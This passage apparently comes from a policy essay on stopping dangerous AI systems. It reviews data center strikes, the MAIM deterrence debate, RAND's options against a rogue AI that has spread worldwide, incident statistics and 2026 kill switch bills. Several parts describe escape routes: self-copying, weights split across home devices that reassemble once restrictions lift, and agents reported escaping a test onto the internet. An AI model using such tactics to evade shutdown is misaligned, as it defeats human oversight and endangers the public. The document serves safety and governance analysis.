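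Amazon divides each region into zones, separate sites that back one another up. The strikes disabled two of the three zones in the Emirates, according to TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*. Many databases accept a change only when most of their copies confirm it, so a database with one copy in each zone can still accept changes after losing one zone, but not two. Amazon left customers responsible for keeping backups in other regions. At the end of April, it still expected repairs to take several months. Khaleej Times' *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months* (2026) reported 37 disrupted services in the Emirates.

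In all three cases, damage to a building took weeks or months to repair, but anyone with a working copy elsewhere suffered little lasting harm. An AI agent that has copied itself to another site would be protected in the same way as Kiwi.com. Such copying can be easy, since the weights of some capable models fit on a memory stick.

Computing power is much harder to replace. If an agent runs on ten sites of equal capacity and an air force destroys nine, the agent loses 90% of its computing power but none of its abilities, and it can spread again from the tenth. Like a power cut, a strike is therefore most useful against a training run or a system confined to one building. A strike also destroys records that might show where the other copies are, and it endangers the building's staff and neighbors. A power cut avoids most of that harm, so a strike makes sense only if nobody with access to the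 building will cooperate.

### Threatening a rival's AI project

The best-known plan for attacking data centers is meant to prevent dangerous AI systems from being built. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that no great power would let a rival build an AI far more capable than humans, because the rival might use it to dominate everyone else or lose control of it. They expect states to threaten to sabotage such projects and call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side attacks because the other could strike back.

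Their ladder has five rungs. The last column considers what each would achieve against an AI that had already escaped.

| Rung | Examples | Effect on an escaped AI |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Reading developers' messages; spying on their devices | Might help locate copies |
| Covert sabotage | Spoiling a training run; making chips fail more often; stealing weights | Little, because training is over; stealing weights creates another copy |
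| Open cyberattack | Deleting code; attacking a data center or its power plant | Could stop the copies at that site |
| Physical attack | Striking a data center or its power plant | Stops the copies at that site for good |
| Wider hostilities | Attacking many data centers; threatening other assets | Puts pressure on a government that may not control the AI |

The main trigger would be an "intelligence recursion", Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's term for AI systems developing their successors without human help. They think physical attacks would probably be unnecessary, but they want the threat to remain believable. Burying a large data center to protect it would make construction take three to five times as long, and saboteurs could interfere during the work. They recommend building data centers far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people, and using inspections to spare those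 that only run ordinary AI services.

### Would the threat work?

A state has to know what its rival is doing before it can threaten the right project. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) doubts that a state could find this out. A model that gets better at programming also gets better at AI research, and developers can improve a model considerably after training it. Even the developers can't reliably predict what it will be able to do, and a foreign government has to judge from a distance. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang hope that the threat of sabotage will persuade rivals to accept inspections, but MIRI points out that this is circular if a state needs the inspections to know when to carry out the threat.

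Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that in most projections an intelligence recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to act. They add that poor visibility makes any AI race dangerous, with or without their plan. That may be true, but it doesn't show that their plan would work when visibility is poor.

The threshold is also vague. A developer can automate its research a little at a time, so that no single step seems to justify an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that vague threats can still deter. American generals have said that a destructive enough cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested where that threshold lies. They also say that early, mild sabotage would tell the rival it had crossed a line. But the rival may mistake covert sabotage for an ordinary software fault and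 miss the warning.

A third problem is that sabotage may only delay a project. Developers can restore the last good copy of a model, and MIRI notes that Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear program, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have affected. Delay may not deter a government that believes the winner will dominate the world. Hendrycks and Khoja think sabotage would still help, because a rival would have to spend money on defenses and might choose less risky research.

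Retaliation is the greatest danger. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, observes that nuclear-armed rivals have so far avoided major direct wars and that China might reasonably expect fierce retaliation for a strike on American soil. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, warn that poor intelligence might lead a state to attack too early, and call the threat "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja describe a bid for world domination the same way, but regard sabotage as self-defense. The sabotaged state would probably disagree, and its view would determine whether it struck back.

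Delaney also cites existing norms against physical strikes on civilian AI projects. The Gulf attacks weaken that point somewhat, since they show that a country at war may hit commercial data centers. They provide little evidence about whether one nuclear power would do this to another in peacetime.

Good security could make the plan more dangerous. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if AI projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, missile strikes would be the only threat left. According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), security would have to be strong enough to keep models from criminals and terrorists but weak enough for rival states to spy on and sabotage the projects. It is hard to see how a developer could keep that balance, especially when its own agents may be trying to escape.

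Delaney estimates about a 70% chance that China would expect a US superintelligence to disempower it. If China did expect this, he gives a 60% chance that it would carry out effective sabotage, and then a 60% chance that the United States would back down. Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that such threats or attacks slow AI development by at least six months. These are one analyst's guesses, but they make it easier for others to see where they disagree. MIRI would prefer to set the limit earlier, at the production of advanced chips or their concentration in data centers, which are easier to monitor.

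### Three options against an AI that has spread worldwide

In the RAND paper *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) assumes that the deterrence plan has failed and that an AI has spread around the world, or soon will, and threatens catastrophe. He considers only measures that the United States might take alone, at short notice and with global reach. He leaves out strikes on power plants and data centers because they would be hard to carry out on that scale.

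**Nuclear electromagnetic pulse.** A nuclear weapon exploding high above the ground produces a burst of energy that sends high voltages through wires and circuits. At its strongest, about 50,000 volts per meter, the pulse would induce 500 volts in an antenna one centimeter long, enough to destroy many small components. But a windowless building with metal siding weakens the field tenfold, and many data centers are built similarly.

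One explosion produces a strong field over only about 100,000 square kilometers, slightly less than the area of Virginia. Vermeer estimates that covering the contiguous United States would take 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land about 150. The explosions would have to be spaced out, because each one disturbs the atmosphere that produces the next pulse.

Delaney expects more damage than Vermeer does, and thinks a few explosions could set AI development back by years. This is partly because he counts damage to the electricity grid, while Vermeer's estimates are for the fast pulse that damages electronics directly. A long blackout would stop data centers once their generators ran out of fuel, but it would also stop hospitals and water pumps.

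Other nuclear powers might also mistake the explosions for the start of a war and fire back. And an AI with shielded machines or stored backups could recover while people were still without power. Vermeer concludes that the pulse may not be viable. He thinks cutting power to specific data centers would probably be better if responders know which ones to target.

**Global internet shutdown.** Cutting the internet would make it harder for an AI to spread and for its copies to work together. Vermeer considers three ways to do it:

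| Target | Whose cooperation it needs | How an AI might get around it |
|---|---|---|
| The routes between networks | Nearly all of the largest backbone companies, most of them probably outside the US | Finding routes through smaller or private networks |
| The domain name system, which turns web addresses into numerical ones | The 12 organizations that run its central servers, nine of them based in the US | Using numerical addresses directly |
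| Internet exchanges and undersea cables | Thousands of people at hundreds of sites | Using satellites, private lines and connections within a country |

Shutting down the domain name system might be too slow to stop an AI from spreading, though it looks like the easiest target because all but three of the twelve organizations that run its root servers are in the United States. The others are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. Many computers keep copies of the system's records, so most lookups would fail only after about a day. By then, an agent that copied itself as fast as those in Palisade Research's tests could have spread to thousands of machines. The shutdown would also harm people more than it would hinder the AI, since people rely on domain names far more than software does.

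Disconnecting the 10 to 20 busiest exchanges and the main groups of undersea cables could disrupt most of the world's internet traffic, but slower routes would remain. Even a partial shutdown could interrupt payments, emergency services and the control systems of power and water companies. The people searching for the AI would lose their means of communication. Vermeer concludes that a shutdown might contain an AI but would not remove it.

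**Specialized counter-AI.** Vermeer describes two kinds of program that could pursue a rogue AI from machine to machine. "Digital vermin" would use up the computing power the AI needs, and a "hunter/killer" AI would find and delete its copies. Both would have to break into computers, as AI agents have already done in tests.

A hunter AI would be difficult to control. If it has to wait for human approval, it may be too slow, but if it can act freely, it could become a second rogue AI. An off switch would help, but the first rogue AI might discover it and use it to shut down the hunter. The hunter could have an advantage in computing power, since it could run on whole data centers while its opponent might have only hijacked machines. Vermeer thinks counter-AI is more likely to work than the other two options, but he calls it highly speculative.

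The three options also interfere with one another. A hunter that spreads over the internet can't spread further once someone shuts the internet down, and an electromagnetic pulse could destroy the computers it runs on. Vermeer suggests using the hunter first, then the shutdown, and the pulse only as a last resort. This order keeps the hunter working for as long as possible, but it also lets the rogue AI keep spreading until the shutdown.

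He concludes that no current tool is likely to be reliable against an AI that has already spread worldwide. If countries planned together beforehand, they could instead use many local stops at once, with less damage.

### When regaining control is costly and when it is impossible

Last resorts such as physical destruction are worth preparing only if someone could still regain control. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) separates cases in which regaining control would be extremely costly from those in which it would be impossible. Responders need a plan to contain the AI, remove it and recover in the first case, but only precautions taken earlier can help in the second.

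He divides the costly cases again. In an adversarial case, an AI deliberately works against human control. In an accidental one, nothing is plotting, but many AI systems interact too quickly for people to supervise, or people have come to depend on them too heavily to switch them off. He sorts the responses into three classes by how much they disrupt:

| Class | Limit of the response | Against an adversarial AI | In an accidental case |
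|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | At most one data center | Closer monitoring, isolating the system | Automatic shutoffs, human checkpoints |
| 1 | Serious restrictions on infrastructure | Shutting down networks and computing sites | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, dividing national networks |
| 2 | Widespread emergency shutdown | Cutting power and production despite catastrophic harm | Shutdowns across several countries |

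Circuit breakers that act automatically and reset quickly, like the halts on stock exchanges, suit accidental cases. An adversarial AI calls for stops that people authorize and keep in place until they confirm the AI is gone. The distinction is useful, but it may be hard to tell early in an emergency which kind of case it is, and Gruetzemacher's framework leaves out detection. Attribution was also a key need in RAND's *Infinite Potential*, an exercise in which participants advised the US president on a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents.

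Lifting the restrictions too early could undo the stop. In one of Gruetzemacher's examples, an AI splits its weights among many home devices and leaves behind a simple program that monitors the news and reassembles the AI when governments relax the restrictions. He therefore thinks Vermeer's hunter programs would be more useful for clearing out such remnants than for the initial emergency. Responders might have to carry the hunter programs to machines by hand if the network were still down. Replacing the affected computers and network equipment would be the surest remedy, but he thinks governments are unlikely to do it unless the damage is already enormous.

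Resilience matters more than any stop in cases where stopping an AI would otherwise be impossible, because it is meant to make stopping possible, though still damaging. Gruetzemacher proposes building robots whose hardware requires regular permission from equipment that people control. Large power plants should have a physical shutdown that hacking can't block, and restarting a plant should take two people on site. With these measures, an AI that had taken over every network would still depend on people for its robots and electricity. The measures would be much less useful if the AI could persuade the people who give permission, or if some countries did not adopt them.

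Resilience also makes costly stops easier to use. Suppose a rogue AI could cause $20 trillion in damage, and a network shutdown would cost $2 trillion and work one time in four. The shutdown is worthwhile only if leaders are at least 40% sure that the danger is real. If better backup systems and stores of food and medicine halve that cost, the threshold falls to 20%, so leaders can act sooner. Gruetzemacher adds that an AI weighing a takeover might be deterred if it expected people to use such a stop.

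He describes resilience as more politically achievable than slowing AI development or making AI systems safe. This seems right for some measures, such as storing food, which is useful in any disaster and doesn't require anyone to agree about AI. But he also notes that no government has yet acted on research into how to feed people after a global catastrophe.

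## Who may order a stop, on what evidence, and when it ends

People often don't use a working stop that is right in front of them. Riders at Davis station passed Steven McCluskey without pressing the escalator's stop button. Perez notes that two of them pulled at him briefly, but that the first call for help came only after about twenty minutes. He also cites a study of security camera footage in which at least one bystander stepped in during nine out of ten public conflicts. Some riders at Davis were evidently willing to help, and may not have thought of the button.

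Airline pilots rarely break off unstable landing approaches, despite their training, a clear rule and full authority to do so. The industry has responded with automated warnings that pilots find hard to ignore.

Trained staff can also misread the evidence. At DuPont's plant in La Porte, Texas, in 2014, high-pressure alarms sounded during a leak of methyl mercaptan, a toxic chemical. Operators blamed a familiar problem with water in the pipes, and four workers died.

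Sometimes people use the stop correctly and nobody answers. In 2013, a motor fault filled a London Underground carriage with smoke at Holland Park station. Passengers pulled the alarm, which worked, but no one told them so. They saw no response and could not open the doors, so about thirteen of them, including children, climbed out onto the track. A company that asks customers to report dangerous AI agents should confirm that someone has received the report.

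### Four questions about any stop

Perez asks four questions about every stop: what can be stopped, who may stop it, what evidence is enough, and whose knowledge counts. The answers get more complicated as the machine does:

| System | What can be stopped | Who may stop it | What evidence is enough | Whose knowledge counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Escalator | The steps, at once and usually safely | Anyone present | A hazard in plain view | Anyone's |
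| Chemical plant | The process, in a fixed order | Qualified operators, regulators, courts | A reading beyond a preset limit | Certified experts and officials |
| Railway | A train, in coordination with the others | Passengers raise an alarm; drivers and controllers respond | Signals defined in a rule book | Passengers' and staff's |
| AI agent | One part at a time, while other parts may keep running | Developer, deployer and infrastructure operator, each for its own part | Mostly whatever the company itself judges to be enough | Split among developer, deployer and users |

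The person who notices a danger often has no authority to stop it. After a 2012 fire at Chevron's refinery in Richmond, California, the state required refineries to let any employee recommend a shutdown and to let the operator in charge of a unit order one. AI law has nothing equivalent. California and Connecticut protect safety staff at frontier developers who report a catastrophic risk, but don't give them the authority to halt anything.

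Rules can also specify in advance what to do when the evidence is unclear. Britain's railways once used detonators, small charges clipped to the rail, to warn of a stalled train ahead. A driver who ran over one had to stop, and under an 1898 rule book he had to treat the absence of any further signal as a danger signal. OpenAI's 30-minute rule likewise makes stopping the default when staff are unsure.

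### What 1,213 incidents show

Perez's finding that about 80% of AI incidents involved no stop comes from the AI Incident Database, a public catalog of reported harms and near harms. The database held 1,480 incidents in May 2026, and Perez used 80 of them to develop his categories. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, then independently classified the other 1,400. Perez set rules for resolving differences between their classifications and decided some of the hard cases himself. He dropped 187 of these incidents because AI was incidental to the harm, leaving 1,213.

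In 972 of these, nothing stopped the system while it was doing harm. A withdrawal after the harm was complete did not count. The other 241 incidents ended in these ways:

| What stopped the system | Incidents |
|---|---|
| A decision by a private organization, such as withdrawing a product | 76 |
| An order from a government agency | 58 |
| A court order | 41 |
| A cutoff by a platform or cloud provider | 34 |
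| An automatic or built-in technical stop | 32 |

So institutions made most of the stops. Among the cases where no stop occurred, Perez judged that a stop was available but unused in 340, and could have existed but did not in 632. He attributes 506 of the 632 to missing legal or institutional authority and the other 126 to missing technology. For agents, missing technology was the more common reason, accounting for 30 of 35 cases.

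The 80% figure is weak evidence of how often people stop dangerous AI in general, because a quick stop that prevents any harm may never reach the news, and so the database. If there were one such unrecorded success for every recorded incident, the share without a stop would fall to about 40%.

The split between legal and technical gaps is even less certain. Perez had the models classify harms from deepfakes and other AI-generated content spread through platforms as legal gaps, because he thought the main thing missing was a duty to remove the content. Both models cited this rule in 249 of the 506 legal cases. Someone who thinks the main thing missing was a reliable way to screen content would count those cases as technical, and the legal share would drop from 80% to 41%.

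The classification has errors too. The two models agreed in 80% of incidents on what had stopped the system, but in only 60% on whether a stop had been feasible. Perez also rechecked 24 cases on which the models had agreed, chosen for their difficulty, and changed the classification of five. The finding that most recorded incidents had no stop is more reliable, since 83% of the 677 incidents that both models classified identically had none.

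The database snapshot lists only two cases of a system resisting being stopped. In 2022, a driverless Cruise taxi pulled away from a police officer who had stopped it, and in 2025 the chatbot Grok kept returning to a political topic despite its operators' first attempts to correct it. Neither is much like the strategic resistance that theorists worry about. The snapshot predates the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face.

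### The June 2026 withdrawal

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It also gave a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers the same model with some safeguards lifted, under the name Claude Mythos 5. In the public version, programs called classifiers detected requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry and sent them to a weaker model.

Three days later, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including those who worked for the company. According to an Axios headline cited by Perez, Anthropic had 90 minutes' notice. That was hardly enough time to build a way to sort users by nationality, so Anthropic withdrew both models from everyone.

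The government pointed to a demonstrated way to get around the safeguards, but it disclosed no specific national security finding. Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and already known, that other public models had similar abilities, and that nobody had shown any harm. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but only through a legal process "grounded in technical facts".

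The government loosened its restrictions on Mythos 5 in late June, and Anthropic made Fable 5 available worldwide again on July 1, nineteen days after the order. In the meantime, Anthropic had trained a classifier that blocked the demonstrated method. The repair shows that the problem was real, but its speed is consistent with Anthropic's claim that the problem was narrow.

Only the technical question among Perez's four had a clear answer, since Anthropic could cut off access. The two sides disagreed about who should decide, what evidence was enough and whose judgment of the model's safety should prevail. The government never published the order or stated its legal basis. Small Wars Journal's *America’s AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarizes law professor Alan Rozenshtein's argument that the United States has enormous power over frontier AI but no coherent standard for using it.

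Export control was also a poor tool. If the model was dangerous because anyone could get around its safeguards, barring only foreigners would have left millions of Americans able to do so. The order removed that risk only because Anthropic could not carry it out as written.

### Two bills in the House

On July 23, 2026, members of the House introduced two bills that would give the government explicit power to stop frontier models. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, proposed the AI Kill Switch Act. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed the broader FRONTIER Act, whose section 8 covers emergency orders.

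| | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act, section 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Who gives the order | Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting the Commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence | Secretary of Commerce, after consulting a new under secretary for AI security |
| Trigger | An incident that has already happened | An imminent catastrophic risk, even before any incident |
| Training | Not covered | Covered |
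| A developer's internal use | Unclear | Covered |
| Duration | No limit stated | Up to 45 days for a provisional order; up to 90 for a final one, which is renewable |
| Appeal | Request for reconsideration within 48 hours, decision within five days, then a federal appeals court; the order stays in force | Administrative hearing; no court can block a provisional order before a final one |
| Maximum penalty for defying an order | $20 million a day | $10 million per violation per day; up to ten years in prison for willful violations |
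| Checking that the developer complied | Required | Not required |
| Duty to build a means of shutdown | Yes | Not explicit |

Officials could act earlier under the FRONTIER Act than under the Kill Switch Act, but only against a much larger danger. The FRONTIER Act requires a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The Kill Switch Act applies to incidents in which a model sabotages a shutdown, hides its actions from a monitor, escapes control, or unintentionally kills ten people or causes $100 million in damage.

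The Kill Switch Act would also allow milder measures than a complete shutdown. Congressman Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026) lists slowing a model down, limiting access to it, suspending it and shutting it down completely. Developers would have to preserve model weights and activity records for investigators.

The attack on Hugging Face prompted the Kill Switch Act, but the bill might not have covered the attack. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill excludes incidents during structured testing and that the attack began in a test of an unreleased OpenAI model. A government lawyer could argue that the test ended once the agents reached the open internet. The FRONTIER Act covers unreleased models, but to use it, officials would have needed to foresee far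 greater damage than the agents caused.

The Kill Switch Act would not cover many developers. It applies only to systems that cost more than $100 million in computing power to train, and only if the company earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. A new company with a dangerous model and no sales would have no duty to build a shutdown mechanism.

Another weakness is the bill's reporting deadline, which is much too slow for an agent that spreads. Developers would have 15 days to report an incident, whereas agents in Palisade Research's tests copied themselves to another machine within an hour. Homeland Security could act sooner if it learned of the incident in some other way.

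The two bills also conflict. The FRONTIER Act would make its own procedure the only way to suspend a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, unless another law expressly referred to it. A short amendment to the Kill Switch Act could resolve the conflict. Congress could also combine the Kill Switch Act's duty to build and verify a shutdown with the FRONTIER Act's time limits and its coverage of training.

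By late November 2026, the Kill Switch Act was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, newly elected to House Democrats' fourth-highest post, wanted it passed before the new Congress began in January. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors were still working out how far it should override state laws. Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, reported a push in August to add rules on containing models during tests. Those rules would address the Hugging Face case more directly.

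Republican Senator John Kennedy tried in September to pass a kill switch requirement quickly, but fellow Republican Rand Paul blocked him, according to *AI kill switch bill is dead* (Mark, 2026). Despite that title, the House bill was not yet dead. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that Senate negotiators were also drafting a bill that would let the government block unsafe models.

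### What existing laws allow

Perez examined forty laws, standards and company policies on AI and found a binding stop requirement in only seven. Three of those, from the European Union, South Korea and Vietnam, provide for stopping a system while it is running. The table includes these three and some related powers and proposals.

| Law or proposal | What it provides | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | The system must have a stop procedure, and a company using it must suspend use if it sees a risk | Originally due in August 2026; the European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025 |
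| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | The Commission can make a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model | Enforceable since August 2026 |
| Korea's informatization law | The head of any central government agency can call for an emergency shutdown to protect life | In force; the provision dates from 2020 |
| Korea's AI law | The science minister can order a company to end a violation | In force since January 2026 |
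| Vietnam's AI law | Authorities can require suspension or recall after a serious incident | In force since March 2026 |
| California's S.B. 1047 | Developers must be able to shut down a model and the versions of it they control | Vetoed in September 2024 |

The company using an AI system and the people it assigns to oversee it decide when to press the stop button that the AI Act requires, and no European official can press it. They have to rely largely on instructions from the provider, the company that built the system, to judge whether there is a risk, so the provider shapes the evidence for stopping it. The Commission's power over general-purpose models concerns their presence on the market, and Perez finds no emergency procedure for using it.

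In Korea, a company must obey an emergency shutdown request unless it has good cause to refuse, but the government can only recommend that companies build the means to comply. Any agency head can make the request, but no agency is responsible for preparing for one. Vietnam's law comes closest to assigning responsibility to both companies and the government, since it requires developers and providers to act after a serious incident and lets the authorities intervene.

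State laws in the US mostly require developers to report incidents. Laws in California and New York (the latter effective January 2027) require a frontier developer to notify an authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Neither law specifies what the authority should do next or gives it the power to stop the model. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the heads of six AI companies signed in September 2026, recommends controls and audits but does not mention halting a system.

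### The case against a government switch

A government could use a shutdown power to punish a company it dislikes. TechRound's *Should Governments Have The Power To Switch Off The World's Most Powerful* cites the Pentagon's attempt to blacklist Anthropic under a procurement law historically reserved for foreign adversaries. A federal judge found that the attempt was probably unlawful retaliation for the company's speech. The example supports the objection but also shows that courts can restrain such abuse.

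The lack of a shutdown law does little to prevent stops, since the government stopped two models without one in June 2026. Perez proposes that each order state its reasons, name the activity to be stopped and expire after a short time unless officials renew it with fresh evidence. The FRONTIER Act has most of these limits, while the Kill Switch Act has few. Even so, a stop lasting 45 days without a court's help could ruin a small developer whose model turned out to be harmless.

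Judicial review also has limits, because a company that wins its case against one shutdown order might soon face another. After the Deepwater Horizon disaster in 2010, the US Interior Department banned deepwater drilling for six months. A court blocked the ban because the department had treated every rig as equally dangerous. The department then withdrew the ban and issued a new one with the same effect, and an appeals court ruled that this was not contempt.

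A switch could also attract attackers. The strongest form of this claim is the title of a Washington Examiner opinion article, *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026). Perez describes a documented case that gives the worry some support. A stranger changed his display name to match that of an AI agent's owner and told the agent to shut down. The agent complied, deleted its files and gave him its administrator privileges.

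How serious this danger is depends on the kind of switch governments want. Under the Kill Switch Act, an official would send an order to a company, whose staff would carry it out. A forger would have to deceive those staff, who could call the department to check. *An AI 'Kill Switch'*, published by ControlAI, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, calls for government-run switches that could stop several companies at once, and suggests an international one as well. These would save time in an emergency, but anyone who broke into one could stop all those companies together. Requiring two agencies to approve each use would make that harder but would save less time.

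A shutdown would hurt people who depend on the model. The Kill Switch Act has the Homeland Security secretary weigh this harm when writing the rules and consider requiring a way to move essential work to a backup system or an earlier version. Perez goes further and would require hospitals, banks and utilities to be able to provide a minimum service without AI. A hospital, for instance, would still have to sort patients by urgency, but could work more slowly than usual. This seems better than exempting critical services from shutdown, since a dangerous agent could do the most harm there.

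Neither House bill would work against a model whose weights anyone can download, because an order to the developer does nothing to the copies on other people's machines. Supporters can fairly reply that the most capable models mostly run on their developers' own services, where an order would work. For downloadable models, Perez proposes emergency authority over the companies that supply computing power, host models or connect agents to their tools. No law he examined contains such authority, and it still wouldn't cover a copy on someone's own computer.

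Many of these disputes are about details that lawmakers have yet to settle. Frazier (2026) warns in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that it is still dangerously unclear who would use the switch, what it would shut off and when that would be justified. Public concern still gives lawmakers a reason to act. In a September 2026 poll that Frazier cites, six in ten American adults saw at least a moderate risk that AI would someday destroy humanity.

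### When nobody knows whose system it is

An official can't order a shutdown without knowing which company to send the order to. Four days passed between Hugging Face's disclosure of the July attack and OpenAI's discovery that its own agents were behind it. During that time, a shutdown power would have been of little use unless officials were willing to stop several developers at once.

Participants in RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercise also needed to find out who was behind their imagined cyberattack, because the right response depended on it. A shutdown order to an American developer would not stop a foreign military's hackers, and retaliating against a foreign government for something an AI did could start a war. But waiting until they were certain would give the attack more time to continue.

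Whether officials should wait for more evidence depends on how much the stop costs. Suppose an attack causes $300 million in damage a day, and officials know that one of three developers' models is behind it but consider each equally likely. If suspending one developer's agents costs $60 million a day, suspending all three developers' agents costs $180 million, and officials should do it at once. If it costs $150 million per developer, suspending all three would cost $450 million a day, more than the attack. Suspending one at random would prevent an average of only $100 million in damage a day, less than the suspension costs. Officials should then wait until they are more than 50% sure that a particular developer's model is responsible, although the damage continues in the meantime.

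That wait would be shorter if every agent carried an identifier that the services it used had to log, because victims could then name the developer in their first report. A hostile agent might use stolen credentials to hide its origin, so officials also need temporary stops that cause little disruption and that they can use against several suspects.

### Conditions for a restart

A stopped system can become dangerous again if nobody secures it. In July 2013, an engineer parked a freight train carrying oil on a slope above Lac-Mégantic, Quebec. He set too few hand brakes, so the train also depended on air brakes, which needed a running locomotive. When the locomotive caught fire, firefighters shut it down, as railway instructions directed. The air pressure leaked away, the train rolled into the town, and the derailment and fire killed 47 people. Canada responded with rules on securing unattended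 trains. For an AI system, the equivalent is to lock up the weights and credentials so that no employee or automatic process can restart it during the investigation.

Aviation has the clearest rules for ending a stop. After the second Boeing 737 MAX crash in March 2019, regulators grounded the aircraft within days, before anyone had established the cause. The US order set no end date, and the Federal Aviation Administration lifted it in November 2020, after specifying the repairs each aircraft needed before flying again. In 2013, the agency had let the Boeing 787 return to service once airlines modified the battery system, without waiting for the accident investigation to end. In both cases, a regulator with its own engineers decided what airlines had to do to remove the risk.

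Perez found no law in force that specifies who may allow a stopped AI system to restart, or on what evidence. The Kill Switch Act doesn't specify this either. The FRONTIER Act is better, because an order would have to state what the developer must correct and the conditions for lifting the order, and Commerce would have to lift it once the developer met them. Anthropic's models returned in June 2026 through a sensible sequence of a repair, a government check and a gradual reopening, but no law required any of those steps.

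Restarting too soon can undo the stop, as it did in July, when OpenAI resumed its evaluations and agents were back on the internet the next day. A restart rule could have required OpenAI to explain how the agents got out, find everything they had left running and have another team check the repair.

Choosing who checks a repair is difficult because the developer knows the system best but loses money every day it stays off. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, with the same access as employees and a right to publish what they find. Anthropic has committed to this, and OpenAI has followed. The arrangement is voluntary, so a company could end it when it most wanted to restart its system. The same evaluators could certify repairs if a law gave them that role.

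Testing a repair against the known failure is not enough, since a slightly different request may still get through. A gradual restart can reveal what the tests missed. Suppose a remaining fault appears once in 10,000 sessions, and the model normally handles a million sessions a day. At full service, the fault would appear about 100 times on the first day. At 1% of usual traffic, it would appear about once a day, with a 95% chance of appearing within three days. A gradual restart is useful only if someone is watching for the fault and has the authority to stop the model again.
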